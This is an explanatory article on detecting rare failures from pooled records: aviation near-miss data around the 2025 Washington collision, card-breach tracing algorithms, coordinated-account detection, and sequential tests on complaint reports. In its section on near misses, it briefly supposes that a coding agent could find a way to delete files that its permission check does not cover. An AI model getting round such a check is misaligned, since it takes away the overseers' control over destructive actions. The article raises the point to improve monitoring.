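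A single airline may have too few flights to notice a rare pattern, so the FAA also supports a national data pool called ASIAS. A contractor removes identifying details from the airlines' reports and recorder data, combines the records, and lets each airline compare itself with the others. By 2024 the pool had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, but PSA waited three to six months for new data to appear in it.

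The FAA also had radar data. One of its systems calculates a risk index for pairs of aircraft from their current distance, predicted closest distance and closing speed. If the index crosses a threshold, the system sends the encounter to a reviewer.

### Who had the data, and why nobody acted

Several organisations had part of the evidence:

| Organisation | What it had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
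| FAA's air traffic organisation | Radar tracks, the risk index, controllers' reports | Routine analysis of where encounters clustered |
| ASIAS | Airlines' reports and recorder data, access to radar distances | Active monitoring of those distances |
| PSA Airlines | Its own reports and recorder data, and summaries from ASIAS | Access to radar distances |
| US Army | Voluntary near-miss reports, none from near this airport | Flight data collected for safety, membership of ASIAS |
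| Controllers in the airport's tower | Direct experience of the crossing | Authority to move the route |

The airlines' collision alarms were of little use at this spot. Jets carry a system that announces nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, commands the pilot to climb or descend. Its designers suppressed the commands below 900 feet during descent because normal operations would often trigger them. From 2021 to 2024, airlines recorded 5,328 traffic announcements caused by helicopters near the airport, but only 78 commands. About half of the airliners using the airport did not record the announcements. ASIAS analysts therefore identified some risk near bridges farther from the runway, where jets were higher, and none at the crossing.

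The rate used to compare airports covers every kind of conflict except those at low altitude, where the jets met the helicopters. Washington looked safer than average on this measure, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights against 21.7 nationwide, and ranked 114th of 257 airports.

From June 2022 to May 2025, the FAA's radar system sent reviewers 874 encounters from the area around the airport, and they classified none as a near midair collision. The FAA's definition of that term includes encounters within 500 feet that create a possibility of collision, and a later analysis of radar tracks found 348 encounters within that distance on two helicopter routes between 2018 and early 2025. Reviewers judged each case separately and, according to the NTSB, mostly checked whether it complied with the regulations.

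The tower's controllers had found the pattern without statistics. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing this part of Route 4. They later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because its charting rules reserved that term for places on the ground. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's air traffic organisation had several opportunities to identify the risk. There was also no standard measure of when aircraft were "too close", so nobody was obliged to respond, however many close encounters were counted.

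### What a limit on single flights misses

An alarm that checks each flight separately can miss a large change across all flights. Suppose helicopters pass landing jets at an average distance of 3,000 feet, with a standard deviation of 700 feet, and a safety office reviews every pass under 500 feet. Then a change in traffic reduces the average to 2,300 feet. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the share of passes under 500 feet rises from 0.018% to 0.5%. With 100 passes a month, this leads to only about one review every two months, and the reviewer may well find that the pilots had each other in sight.

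The change shows up much sooner in the average. For 100 independent passes, the standard error of the average is 700/√100 = 70 feet, so a 700-foot drop is ten standard errors in the first month. But the analyst has to keep the data on all the tolerated passes, as well as the few that broke the limit.

Watching for change would probably not have been enough in Washington, where controllers had been worried about the route for over a decade. A danger that has always been there is part of the baseline, so it doesn't show up as a change. Finding it requires comparing different places, or comparing the distances between aircraft with a distance that engineers consider safe. After the accident, the FAA used radar data to map where helicopters and airliners had come closest, and it could have done so years earlier.

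### Finding unusual flights without preset limits

Whoever sets the limits also has to anticipate what can go wrong. *Multiple Kernel Learning for Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection* (Das, Matthews and colleagues, 2010) describes an alternative, developed by NASA researchers, that compares whole flights. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. The method uses one kernel for sequences of switch settings, such as flaps and autopilot modes, and another for continuous readings, such as speed and altitude.

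To compare switch settings, the method finds the longest series of actions that both flights contain in the same order, and divides its length by the square root of the product of the two sequences' lengths. If one crew makes four changes and another makes three of the same four in the same order, the score is 3/√(4 × 3) = 0.87. A crew that makes all the right changes in an odd order gets a lower score, although no single setting is beyond a limit. The two kernels then form a weighted average:

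K = ηK_switches + (1 − η)K_readings,

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. Finally, an algorithm called a one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of the flights and treats those outside it as anomalies. The analyst chooses roughly what share may fall outside, so the number of anomalies doesn't indicate how safe the airline is.

*Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events Using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms* (Matthews and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to commercial flights and found significant events with environmental, mechanical and human causes. Independent experts checked the anomalies.

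Cluster analysis first turns each flight into a list of readings taken at fixed points after takeoff or before landing. An algorithm compresses the lists and looks for groups of flights that lie close together. Flights with too few close neighbours are anomalies. *Anomaly Detection in Onboard-Recorded Flight Data Using Cluster Analysis* (Li, Gariel and colleagues, 2011) reports an early test on 365 flights, which picked out landings with too much speed or height, unusual pitch movements, abnormal flap settings or strong winds.

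*Analysis of Flight Data Using Clustering Techniques for Detecting Abnormal Operations* (Li, Das, Hansman and colleagues, 2015) compared the two methods on 365 Boeing 777 flights and 25,519 Airbus A320 flights. Both found operationally significant anomalies that preset limits missed. Clustering did better with continuous readings, and NASA's method was more sensitive to switch settings. An unusual flight isn't necessarily dangerous, so experts still have to judge each anomaly.

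Neither method would likely have found the Washington crossing from flight-recorder data alone. An airliner's recorder does not routinely store its distance from every nearby helicopter. Even if it did, a method that looks for isolated flights would have treated these encounters as normal, because about 13 within a mile happened every day. An analyst would have had to examine the groups as well as the outliers.

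### A test for many weak deviations

Higher criticism is a test for cases where no single flight is unusual enough to stand out, but too many are slightly unusual. The statistician John Tukey suggested the idea, and Donoho and Jin (2004) developed it in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*.

Suppose an analyst gives each of 10,000 flights a p-value, the probability that an ordinary flight would look at least as unusual. If nothing is wrong, about 1% of flights, or 100, should have p-values under 0.01. The standard deviation of that count is

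√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9.95.

If the analyst finds 150, the excess of 50 is about five standard deviations (50/9.95). A Bonferroni correction could miss this excess, because with 10,000 tests it requires at least one flight to have a p-value below 0.000005.

The threshold of 0.01 is arbitrary, so the full test tries many. It sorts the *n* p-values from smallest to largest and calculates, for each position *i*,

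HC(*i*) = √*n* × (*i*/*n* − p(*i*)) / √[p(*i*) × (1 − p(*i*))],

where p(*i*) is the *i*-th smallest value. The test statistic is the largest result among the smaller p-values. The analyst needs a critical value that covers the whole search, usually from simulation.

The calculation assumes that the flights are independent, but they often aren't, because flights on the same stormy afternoon tend to be unusual together. Suppose the 10,000 flights come in groups of 50 that share weather, and whether one flight has a p-value under 0.01 has a correlation of 0.1 with whether another flight in its group does. The variance is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, the standard deviation is about 24, and the same excess is only about two standard deviations. The calculation also assumes that the p-values are accurate. If 1.5% of ordinary flights fall below 0.01, the analyst should expect 150.

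Higher criticism shows that something is wrong with the set, but doesn't identify the flights responsible. About 100 of the 150 are probably ordinary. The analyst can then look for a feature that is more common among the 150 than expected. If a runway with 4% of landings accounts for 60 of them instead of about 6, that runway is a good place to start investigating. The search for such features needs its own correction for multiple testing.

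### What US authorities changed

Two days after the collision, the FAA restricted helicopters near the airport. In March 2025 it closed the part of Route 4 beside the airport and, according to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, ended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes within five miles. It made the helicopter restrictions permanent in January 2026, with exceptions for essential flights.

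The agency also began looking for similar places. AIN's *In Wake of Crash, FAA Looking at Mixed Traffic at Multiple Airports* (2025) reports that the agency started with ten "hot spots", and that senators asked its acting head why it had not acted on the earlier data. The agency used machine learning to search incident reports and other records, much as AI developers now search logs of their models' behaviour. It concentrated first on an airport in Las Vegas, where controllers were not warning returning tour helicopters and airliners about each other. The FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025) attributes a 30% drop in "proximity events" in three weeks to closer control and more warnings.

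That result is encouraging but weak evidence by itself. A 30% drop reaches two standard deviations only if the previous three weeks had at least about 75 events. Places that investigators pick for their bad figures also tend to improve somewhat by chance. In a longer trial near Los Angeles, the FAA lowered the flight pattern around Van Nuys Airport by 200 feet during 2025. The FAA (2026) found fewer collision alerts among jets landing at nearby Burbank and made the change permanent.

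Close calls continued elsewhere. Within four days in early 2026, helicopters had to turn away from airplanes landing at San Antonio and Burbank. The FAA cited both cases on March 18, 2026, when it suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes around busy airports nationwide. Controllers must now use radar to keep the aircraft specific distances apart.

The NTSB also recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of where they happen, and promptly tell everyone involved in one. Prompt notice would help helicopter operators, many of whom had not known that their aircraft were setting off alarms in jets. One changed its procedures after it found out. The NTSB noted that the FAA's first national review of helicopter routes, in April 2025, had left out Washington, which the FAA planned to review separately.

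By September 2026, the FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in four major cities and was working on six more, according to *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'* (Ryan, 2026). The NTSB considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable. One dispute was over equipment that displays the positions other aircraft broadcast. In simulations, it would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision rather than 20. Congressional leaders agreed in principle in November to require it, according to *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA* (Ryan, 2026). The Army has postponed resuming training flights near the airport until at least January 2027.

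### When a near miss is a useful warning

A precursor is a harmless event that shares causes with a serious one and happens more often. Precursors matter because serious accidents are too rare to monitor directly. The NTSB's count covered 39 months without a collision, but that record alone rules out only a collision rate above one every 13 months, at 95% confidence.

AI systems also have near misses. If a permission check stops a coding agent from deleting files it should keep, the developer has a record of a failure that did no damage. If a pharmacist corrects a chatbot's wrong dose before it causes harm, the developer may never hear about it. US regulators collect reports of automated-driving crashes, but when a driver takes over just in time, there is no crash to report.

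The main objection is that a precursor is useful only if it shares causes with the accident. A coding agent's arithmetic mistakes are easy to count but may be unrelated to whether it deletes files. The Washington collision shows how a plausible precursor can mislead. Collision-avoidance commands indicate that aircraft are getting too close, but the recorded ones came from higher altitudes and other places. The airport's low rate of commands was therefore not evidence that the crossing was safe.

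Reducing one precursor can also move the risk elsewhere. *FAA, Coast Guard Disagree on D.C. Airspace Safety* (Daleo, 2026) describes a Coast Guard complaint that the new rules around Washington make helicopter collisions more likely. The FAA says the data do not support this.

Developers can test whether a precursor and a failure share causes by tracing examples of both through the logs to see whether the same kind of request triggers both. They can also check whether the two rates rise and fall together across model versions, and whether a fix for one reduces the other. For the coding agent, they would need to count successful deletions as well as blocked ones, because blocked attempts would become rarer if the agent stopped trying to delete files, but also if it found a way to delete them that the permission check didn't cover.

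## Card breaches: finding the one shop that defrauded customers share

Banks routinely trace failures back through logs, because criminals often steal card details from shops. The thieves may wait weeks, then use the details at places unconnected with the theft. The cardholder sees one strange charge, and the bank refunds it. Each case looks isolated, but the bank also has a record of where the customer used the card beforehand.

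Common-point-of-purchase analysis searches those records for a place where many defrauded customers had used their cards. In a guide for banks, Visa (2016) defines the common point as a merchant, payment processor or other institution that handled a legitimate purchase on each card before the fraud.

The common point is sometimes a company connected to several shops. In 2017, fraud teams at several banks were investigating fraud on cards that customers had used at a handful of expensive US restaurants. Two of the teams shared their lists of restaurants with KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site, which found that a single company ran nearly all of them. The site attributed the breach to a payment-system vendor. A bank that checked only individual restaurants would have seen just part of the evidence at each one.

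### Comparing 60 cards with an expected 4

Suppose a bank has 200 defrauded cards, and 2% of all its cards have a recent purchase at a certain shop. If the shop had nothing to do with the fraud, about 2% of the defrauded cards, or 4, should have a purchase there. The bank finds 60. The standard deviation of the count is

√(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 2,

so the excess is about 28 standard deviations. Even if the bank checked a million merchants and applied a Bonferroni correction, 19 cards would be enough for a signal.

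The comparison with the expected count matters because popular merchants appear in almost everyone's history. A supermarket that half of all customers use should appear on about 100 of the 200 cards, so a ranking by raw count would put it above the breached shop.

Allowing for popularity is not always enough, particularly when several breaches happen at once. Suppose thieves have also breached a petrol station, and an innocent supermarket stands between it and the shop. The supermarket attracts 20% of the bank's customers in general, but 60% of those who use either breached place. If no defrauded card has purchases at both breached places, the counts might be:

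| Location | Share of all cards | Expected among 200 defrauded cards | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached shop | 2% | 4 | 60 |
| Breached petrol station | 2% | 4 | 50 |
| Innocent supermarket | 20% | 40 | 84 |

The supermarket has the most defrauded cards, nearly eight standard deviations more than expected. If the bank sets aside the shop's 60 cards, the supermarket still appears on 48 of the remaining 140, against 28 expected. The excess disappears only when the bank also sets aside the petrol station's 50 cards, which leaves the supermarket on 18 of 90. The bank therefore has to find both breaches before it can clear the supermarket.

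Visa's guide advises banks to leave out cards whose fraud an earlier breach already explains. It also recommends looking at cards with few purchases, because they leave fewer merchants to suspect. Banks should normally report a suspected breach only when it involves at least 10 accounts, and should search only the last 90 to 180 days, because older breaches are harder to investigate.

### BreachRadar: dividing the blame

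*BreachRadar* (Araujo, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) automated this process of elimination. It assumes that thieves usually steal a card's details only once, so strong evidence against one location should weaken the case against the others in that card's history.

The algorithm begins by dividing the blame for each defrauded card equally among all the places where the customer used it. It then adds up the blame at each location and calculates a score:

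score = (total blame + 0.2) / (number of cards used there + 15.2).

Like the half-report in the drug-safety formula, the constants keep a location with few customers from getting a high score by chance. If each location received all the blame for its defrauded cards, a location with 3 defrauded cards out of 6 would score 15%, and one with 200 out of 600 would score 33%.

Next, the algorithm divides the blame for each card again, this time in proportion to the scores:

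location's share of blame = location's score / sum of scores of all places in the card's history.

It repeats the two steps until the scores stop changing.

Suppose the bank in the example has 10,000 cards, so 200 have a purchase at the breached shop and 2,000 at the supermarket, and each defrauded card has ten places in its history. In the first round, the shop receives a tenth of the blame for each of its 60 defrauded cards, for a total of 6 and a score of 2.9%. The supermarket receives more blame in total, 8.4, but scores only 0.4% because it has ten times as many customers.

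Suppose a defrauded card has both the shop and the supermarket in its history, along with eight ordinary merchants that score about 0.23% each. The shop's share of the blame for this card rises from 10% to 56%, and the supermarket's falls to 8%. When the algorithm recalculates the scores, the shop's rises to about 16% while the supermarket's stays at about 0.4%, and further rounds widen the gap.

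The paper interprets the score as the probability that thieves compromised the location. But the shop's score in this example could not exceed 28% even if the breach were certain, because most of its customers have not yet been defrauded. The score is therefore more useful for ranking suspected locations than as a probability.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of real payment records, each with more than a billion transactions over more than a year. They treated each payment terminal in each week as a separate location, since a thief might copy cards at a terminal for only a few days. After they removed locations with fewer than five defrauded cards, each dataset still had at least 1.5 million locations.

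Nobody had a complete list of the real breaches, so the researchers planted artificial ones in the data. They chose a set of locations and marked each card used there as defrauded with a fixed probability. When that probability was 10%, over 90% of the locations BreachRadar flagged were breached (precision), and it flagged over 90% of the breached locations (recall). It did much better than ranking locations by their share of defrauded cards, even when the researchers added the same protection against small numbers to the ranking.

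The method did worse when the researchers made the labels less reliable by doubling the number of defrauded cards, with the extra ones marked at random. With the same 10% probability, it could still find about 75% of the planted breaches, but only at a precision of 50%, so half of the locations it flagged had not been breached. Planted breaches are also more uniform than real ones, because every breached location loses cards at the same rate.

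Some evidence suggests that the method also finds real breaches. It identified several that had been in the news, including one at the supermarket chain Schnucks that exposed 2.4 million cards. It also identified some that were first reported more than six months after the last transaction in the data. The researchers estimated that a bank could have prevented over $2 million of fraud in six weeks by replacing every card used at a location that scored above 10%, even at $10 per replacement. Only 17% of those cards would otherwise have been used for fraud, so most of the replacements would have been unnecessary.

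### Groups that act together

BreachRadar needs a list of defrauded cards to start from, but some kinds of fraud leave no such list. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) examined Facebook Likes that criminals had generated to make Pages seem popular. Nobody could tell whether an individual Like was sincere, so the researchers looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike.

CopyCatch searches for groups of accounts that have Liked the same Pages, with the group's Likes for any one Page all falling within the same short period. The periods for different Pages can be months apart. The numbers of accounts and Pages must each reach a set minimum. The paper's example uses 20 accounts, five Pages and one-week periods, but Facebook's actual limits are secret.

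Ordinary users would rarely match so closely by chance. If one user in 1,000 Likes a given Page in a given week, and the choices are independent, the chance that a particular user Likes five given Pages, each in a given week, is 0.001⁵, or one in 10¹⁵. But choices are not always independent. Fans of a band might Like all its members' Pages on the day it releases an album, so the limits must be strict enough to exclude such groups.

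The researchers checked by hand 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had found in February 2013, and concluded that the Likes in all 22 were generated deceptively. With a sample that small, the true share of false alarms could still be as high as 13%. Malicious browser extensions generated the Likes in 13 of the groups and fake accounts in only five, so many of the accounts may have belonged to real people who did not know their browsers were generating Likes. In tests on artificial data, CopyCatch produced no false alarms and found nearly all the accounts in large planted attacks, but a single run often missed attacks that only just met its limits.

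Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, looked for groups without using time at all. Their method searches for a dense block, a set of accounts and targets with unusually many links between them. A target might be a product that the accounts review or another user whom they follow. The block's score is

density = total weight of the links inside the block / number of accounts and targets in it.

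Links to popular targets get less weight, because celebrities have many followers without buying any. A link to a target with a million links counts about a fifth as much as one to a target with ten. Fraudulent accounts may also follow celebrities to look normal, but those links lie outside the block and don't reduce its density.

FRAUDAR starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes whichever account or target contributes least. When nothing is left, it returns the densest set it found along the way. Checking every possible set would be impractical, but this shortcut is proven to always find a set at least half as dense as the densest one.

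Researchers planted 200 fake reviewers and 200 fake products in a sample of Amazon reviews. The F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 when the fake reviewers had reviewed an average of at least eight fake products each (4%). It stayed above 0.95 even when they also reviewed ordinary products.

The researchers also applied the method to a 2009 copy of Twitter's network, with 41.7 million users. It found a block in which 4,031 accounts followed 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible links between the two groups present, compared with fewer than one in a million across the whole network. Reviewers then judged samples of accounts by their profiles and tweets, without knowing which came from the block. They classed 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of accounts outside the block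 with similar numbers of followers. The block clearly contained more suspicious accounts than the comparison group, but belonging to it was weak evidence against any particular account.

### Networks of accounts that copy an AI model

AI companies also look for coordinated accounts. One reason is distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but a rival can use it to copy a model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude, Anthropic's model, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

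The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a regular user. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which seems harmless by itself. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed the largest, which involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against the whole network, instead of banning accounts one at a time. Outsiders can't easily check its attributions because the account records are private. The February announcement gives no figure for how often its detection tools flag legitimate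 customers.

### Replacing shops with software components

Araujo and colleagues suggest that their method could also trace food poisoning or faulty car parts. To apply it to AI failures, a developer replaces cards with sessions and merchants with the components that each session used:

| Card fraud | AI failure |
|---|---|
| Defrauded card | Failed session |
| Merchant | Tool, document source, system prompt or software build |
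| Terminal in a given week | Version of a component in a given week |
| Share of all cards used at the merchant | Share of all sessions that used the component |

Suppose a shop's AI assistant has quoted the wrong refund in 200 sessions. It consulted a certain price list in 60 of them (30%), but consults that list in only 2% of all sessions. The calculation is the same as for the breached shop, and the developer can then check the price list for a mistake.

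The comparison can't identify a component that every session uses. If all sessions have the same system prompt, it will appear in all 200 failures whether or not it caused them. To test the prompt, the developer has to compare periods before and after a change to it, or run the same requests with a different prompt.

Software failures also differ from card theft in that they often occur only when two components are used together. A tool may work well until a new software build changes the format of its input. BreachRadar would divide the blame between the tool and the build, although neither causes the failure alone. The developer can instead treat each pair of components as a location, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs, and the correction for multiple testing has to cover them all.

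Developers can also gather more evidence by repeating a failed task. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) describes a method for doing this in systems where several AI agents work together. The method runs the task again many times and scores each action in the original attempt by how often it recurs in the new ones, because the researchers observed that the action responsible for a failure often recurs when the agents try again.

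It is difficult to identify which agent caused a single failure, but mistakes about individual cases matter less when a developer pools many cases. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) compared three automated methods of deciding which agent had caused a failure. The methods were often wrong about individual cases, but when their results were added up, all three correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures. But that agent may just have done the most work. To find out whether it is unusually unreliable, a developer has to divide its failures by the number of times it acted, just as a bank tracing a card breach has to allow for a supermarket's popularity.

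### What developers need to record

The developer needs a log of which components each session used, including the sessions that went well, because the expected count of 4 depends on them. A random sample is enough if logging every session is too expensive. If 2% of 10,000 sampled sessions used a component, the margin of error on that share is about 0.3 percentage points. The log does not need the conversation text, so it is cheaper to store and poses less risk to privacy.

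Each entry should identify the exact version of the system prompt, the software build and every tool and document, because a document's name may stay the same when its contents change. Each entry also needs a time, because a tool that the assistant called after its mistake can't have caused it. Visa likewise tells banks to count only purchases made before the fraud. The list of components should include the machine that answered, which was decisive in Claude's serving faults of 2025, and any outside supplier of a test environment. The developer must keep the log as long as complaints about a session may still arrive.

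Even with a perfect log, the developer still has to know which sessions failed. Card fraud usually produces a confirmed label because customers notice charges they did not make and want their money back, but someone who gets a plausible wrong answer from an AI system may never learn that it was wrong.

Missing labels delay detection, and they create false suspects if failures are easier to notice with some components than with others. Suppose a coding tool that appears in 2% of sessions runs automatic tests, so users report 30% of its failures, compared with 3% in all other sessions. Even if the tool fails no more often than the rest of the system, it will account for about 34 of every 200 reported failures instead of the expected 4, an excess much like the one a breached shop produces.

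A developer can avoid this bias by checking a random sample of sessions in the same way, whichever components they used. But if one session in 10,000 fails, finding 200 failures would mean checking about two million sessions, so an automated grader would have to do most of the checking. If the grader wrongly marked one good session in 10,000 as a failure, it would produce about as many false failures as real ones, the level of noise that reduced BreachRadar's precision to 50%.

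## Vaccine, loan and medical-scribe reports: testing subgroups as complaints arrive

When a developer can't check enough sessions to find the failures, the people affected have to supply the missing labels. One way to collect these labels is aggregated individual reporting, in which people report bad experiences with one particular system, and an organisation pools the reports as they arrive and acts when they form a worrying pattern. The US vaccine database already works like this, but Dai and colleagues, who proposed the approach for AI, wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no public version in mainstream use for an AI system. Public AI incident databases mostly hold news stories about many different systems, so an analyst can learn little about any one system by counting the entries.

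The response to a pattern depends on who collects the reports. A developer can fix the fault and knows when it last changed the system, but it can also ignore an unwelcome result. A regulator or charity can apply legal or public pressure, but usually knows little beyond what the reports contain. A hospital that buys an AI product can't repair it, but can change how staff use it and press the supplier to fix it.

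Pooled reports have already exposed uneven harm from an algorithm. As Dai and colleagues recount, the software organisation Mozilla used a browser extension in 2020 and 2021 to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. Mozilla could analyse its data at the end of the study, but when a system may be harming people now, analysts need a test they can repeat after every report. Dai and colleagues published one in 2025.

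### From a share of reports to a rate of harm

The test compares each subgroup's share of the reports with its share of the users. It raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the share of reports is more than β times the share of users, where β is a threshold the analyst chooses. Disproportionality analysis makes a similar comparison between products, but without data on who uses them.

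Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's 10,000 users and files 35 of the 200 reports, or 17.5%. Its share of the reports is then 1.75 times its share of the users. Its members may experience more harm, or they may report harm more readily. The two explanations multiply:

share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative reporting.

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate for all users. Relative reporting is the number of reports the group files per incident, divided by the average for all users. The equation holds because reports per user equal incidents per user times reports per incident. In the example, the group files 3.5 reports per 100 users and all users together file 2 per 100, so the ratio is again 1.75.

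The analyst can't observe relative reporting, but may be willing to assume that it stays below some maximum. In the example that Dai and colleagues give, no group files more than 1.25 times as many reports per incident as the average. Then

relative risk ≥ 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4,

so the group experiences harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

The conclusion depends heavily on that maximum. If relative reporting could be as high as 2, the relative risk could be as low as 0.875, which means less harm than average. If a group is reluctant to complain, its reports understate the harm it experiences. A group that files half as many reports per incident as the average must experience 3.5 times the average rate of harm before its share of reports reaches 1.75 times its share of users.

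### A bet after every report

The best of the three versions that the researchers tried works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that a group's share of the reports is above a cut-off, which is β times its share of the users. After each report, the gambler's money is multiplied by

- 1 + λ × (1 − cut-off) if the report comes from the group,
- 1 − λ × cut-off if it doesn't,

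where λ (lambda) is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1.

For a group with 10% of the users and β = 2, the cut-off is 20%. With λ = 1, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If half the reports come from the group, the money grows quickly.

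The test keeps the natural logarithm of this sum, so that evidence adds up from one report to the next. A report from the group adds 0.59 and any other report subtracts 0.22. The alarm goes off at

ln(number of groups / α),

where α (alpha) is the acceptable chance of any false alarm. For 29 groups and α = 0.1, that is ln(290) = 5.67, which means the gambler has turned $1 into $290. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, someone who plays a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever doing so, however long the game lasts. Across 29 groups, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, even if the analyst looks after every report.

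If half the reports come from the group, the evidence grows by an average of 0.18 per report and reaches the alarm level of 5.67 after about 31 reports. Testing more groups adds little to the wait. With 1,000 groups, the alarm level rises to 9.21, which takes about 51 reports. A weaker excess lengthens the wait much more. If the group files 30% of the reports instead of 50%, the test needs about 200 reports, even with the best choice of λ. The best λ isn't known in advance, so the test starts with λ at zero and adjusts it after each report, which makes the test somewhat slower than these figures suggest.

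The other two versions count the group's reports and raise an alarm when the count is far enough above the cut-off. One has the same guarantee against false alarms but is usually slower. The other is faster, but its guarantee is only approximate when there are few reports.

### Replaying the myocarditis reports

To see how soon the test could have worked, Dai and colleagues replayed the US vaccine database's reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β to 2 and α to 0.1. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021:

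| Version of the test | Men aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Betting | 61 reports (March 23) | 241 reports (May 8) |
| Counting, full guarantee | 69 reports (March 28) | 530 reports (May 30) |
| Counting, approximate guarantee | 34 reports (February 22) | 256 reports (May 10) |

Raising β to 3 delayed the betting test's first alarm only to April 5, after 80 reports. The alarm for teenage boys came later partly because few of them could get the vaccine. US authorities initially allowed the vaccine only from age 16 and extended it to ages 12 to 15 in May (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021, *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients*).

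Health agencies received their first warning before the replay's alarm. On February 28, Israel told US and European authorities about roughly 40 cases, according to *Real-time pharmacovigilance and cardiac risk communication during the COVID-19 vaccination campaign*. The European regulator began a review in April, as *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* describes.

In the United States, a safety group at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discussed the cases in May. CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) for May 17 notes relatively few cases, mostly in adolescents and young adults and more often in males. Rates in the agency's monitoring systems were no higher than expected. CDC's *COVID-19 VaST Work Group Report* (2021) for May 24 describes more cases than expected in the vaccine database among people aged 16 to 24 after their second dose. A separate system based on health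 records still showed no excess.

On June 23 the group called a link in adolescents and young adults "likely", as Rivas (2021) reported in *Data suggests 'likely' link between COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, rare heart issues*. The US vaccine fact sheets mentioned myocarditis from June 25. On July 9 European regulators recommended listing it as a side effect, according to *Acute myocarditis following Comirnaty vaccination in a healthy man*.

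The replay's alarm therefore came two months before the CDC group described an excess in the same database, but about three weeks after Israel's warning. The comparison favors the test because the researchers already knew which side effect to examine. They suggest that published case studies could have pointed an analyst to myocarditis in early 2021. Without such a clue, the analyst might have had to test 1,000 conditions in each of the 29 groups, which would raise the alarm level from 5.67 to 12.6. If evidence had kept accumulating at the same pace, the alarm would have come after about 135 reports, in late April, still a month before the CDC group's finding.

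The alarm is also weaker evidence than the CDC's comparison with expected rates. The researchers chose β = 2 to allow for mistaken reports. If nobody had myocarditis, and no group filed mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate, no group's share of the reports could exceed twice its share of vaccinated people. An alarm therefore implies that some of the young men really had myocarditis, but not that the vaccine caused it. Myocarditis is more common in young men anyway, so they could be overrepresented even if the vaccine were harmless. An analyst would still have to compare their cases with the background rate for men of the same age.

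Later evidence supported the signal. *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24* describes a review of 1,991 myocarditis reports in the US database, of which 1,626 met the case definition. Males accounted for 82% of those cases. The highest rate was 10.6 per 100,000 doses, in boys aged 16 and 17 after their second Pfizer dose.

The health-records system may have shown no excess in May because it covered too few young people. A later analysis, reported by ContagionLive, estimated only 6.3 extra cases per million doses in the first week after vaccination among people aged 12 to 39.

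### Mortgage applicants and the cost of a higher β

The same paper includes a harder test, based on US mortgage applications from 2019. The news site The Markup had found racial disparities in approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances. The researchers asked whether complaints could have revealed the problem. They used data on 183,000 applicants at three of the largest lenders and defined harm as a rejection despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They grouped applicants by combinations of race, sex and age, and had 115 groups after dropping the smallest.

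The researchers simulated complaints in three ways because nobody had filed any. In the first, rejected applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain (90%) and those with the worst finances the least likely (10%). In the second, every rejected applicant complained. The third reversed the first, so most complaints came from people whose rejections did not count as harm.

The table shows how many reports the betting test needed for its first alarm, averaged over 100 random orderings:

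| β | Healthy finances, more complaints | Everyone complains | Healthy finances, fewer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

In the slowest setting, one of the 100 runs had still not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports.

The wait grows so steeply because a higher β brings the cut-off closer to the group's actual share of complaints. Suppose a group makes up 2% of applicants and files 4% of complaints. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 moves the cut-off from 2.4% to 3.6%, and the number of reports the test needs rises from about 1,500 at best to about 32,000. Smaller groups also take longer. A group a tenth the size with the same twofold excess would need about 16,000 reports even with β = 1.2.

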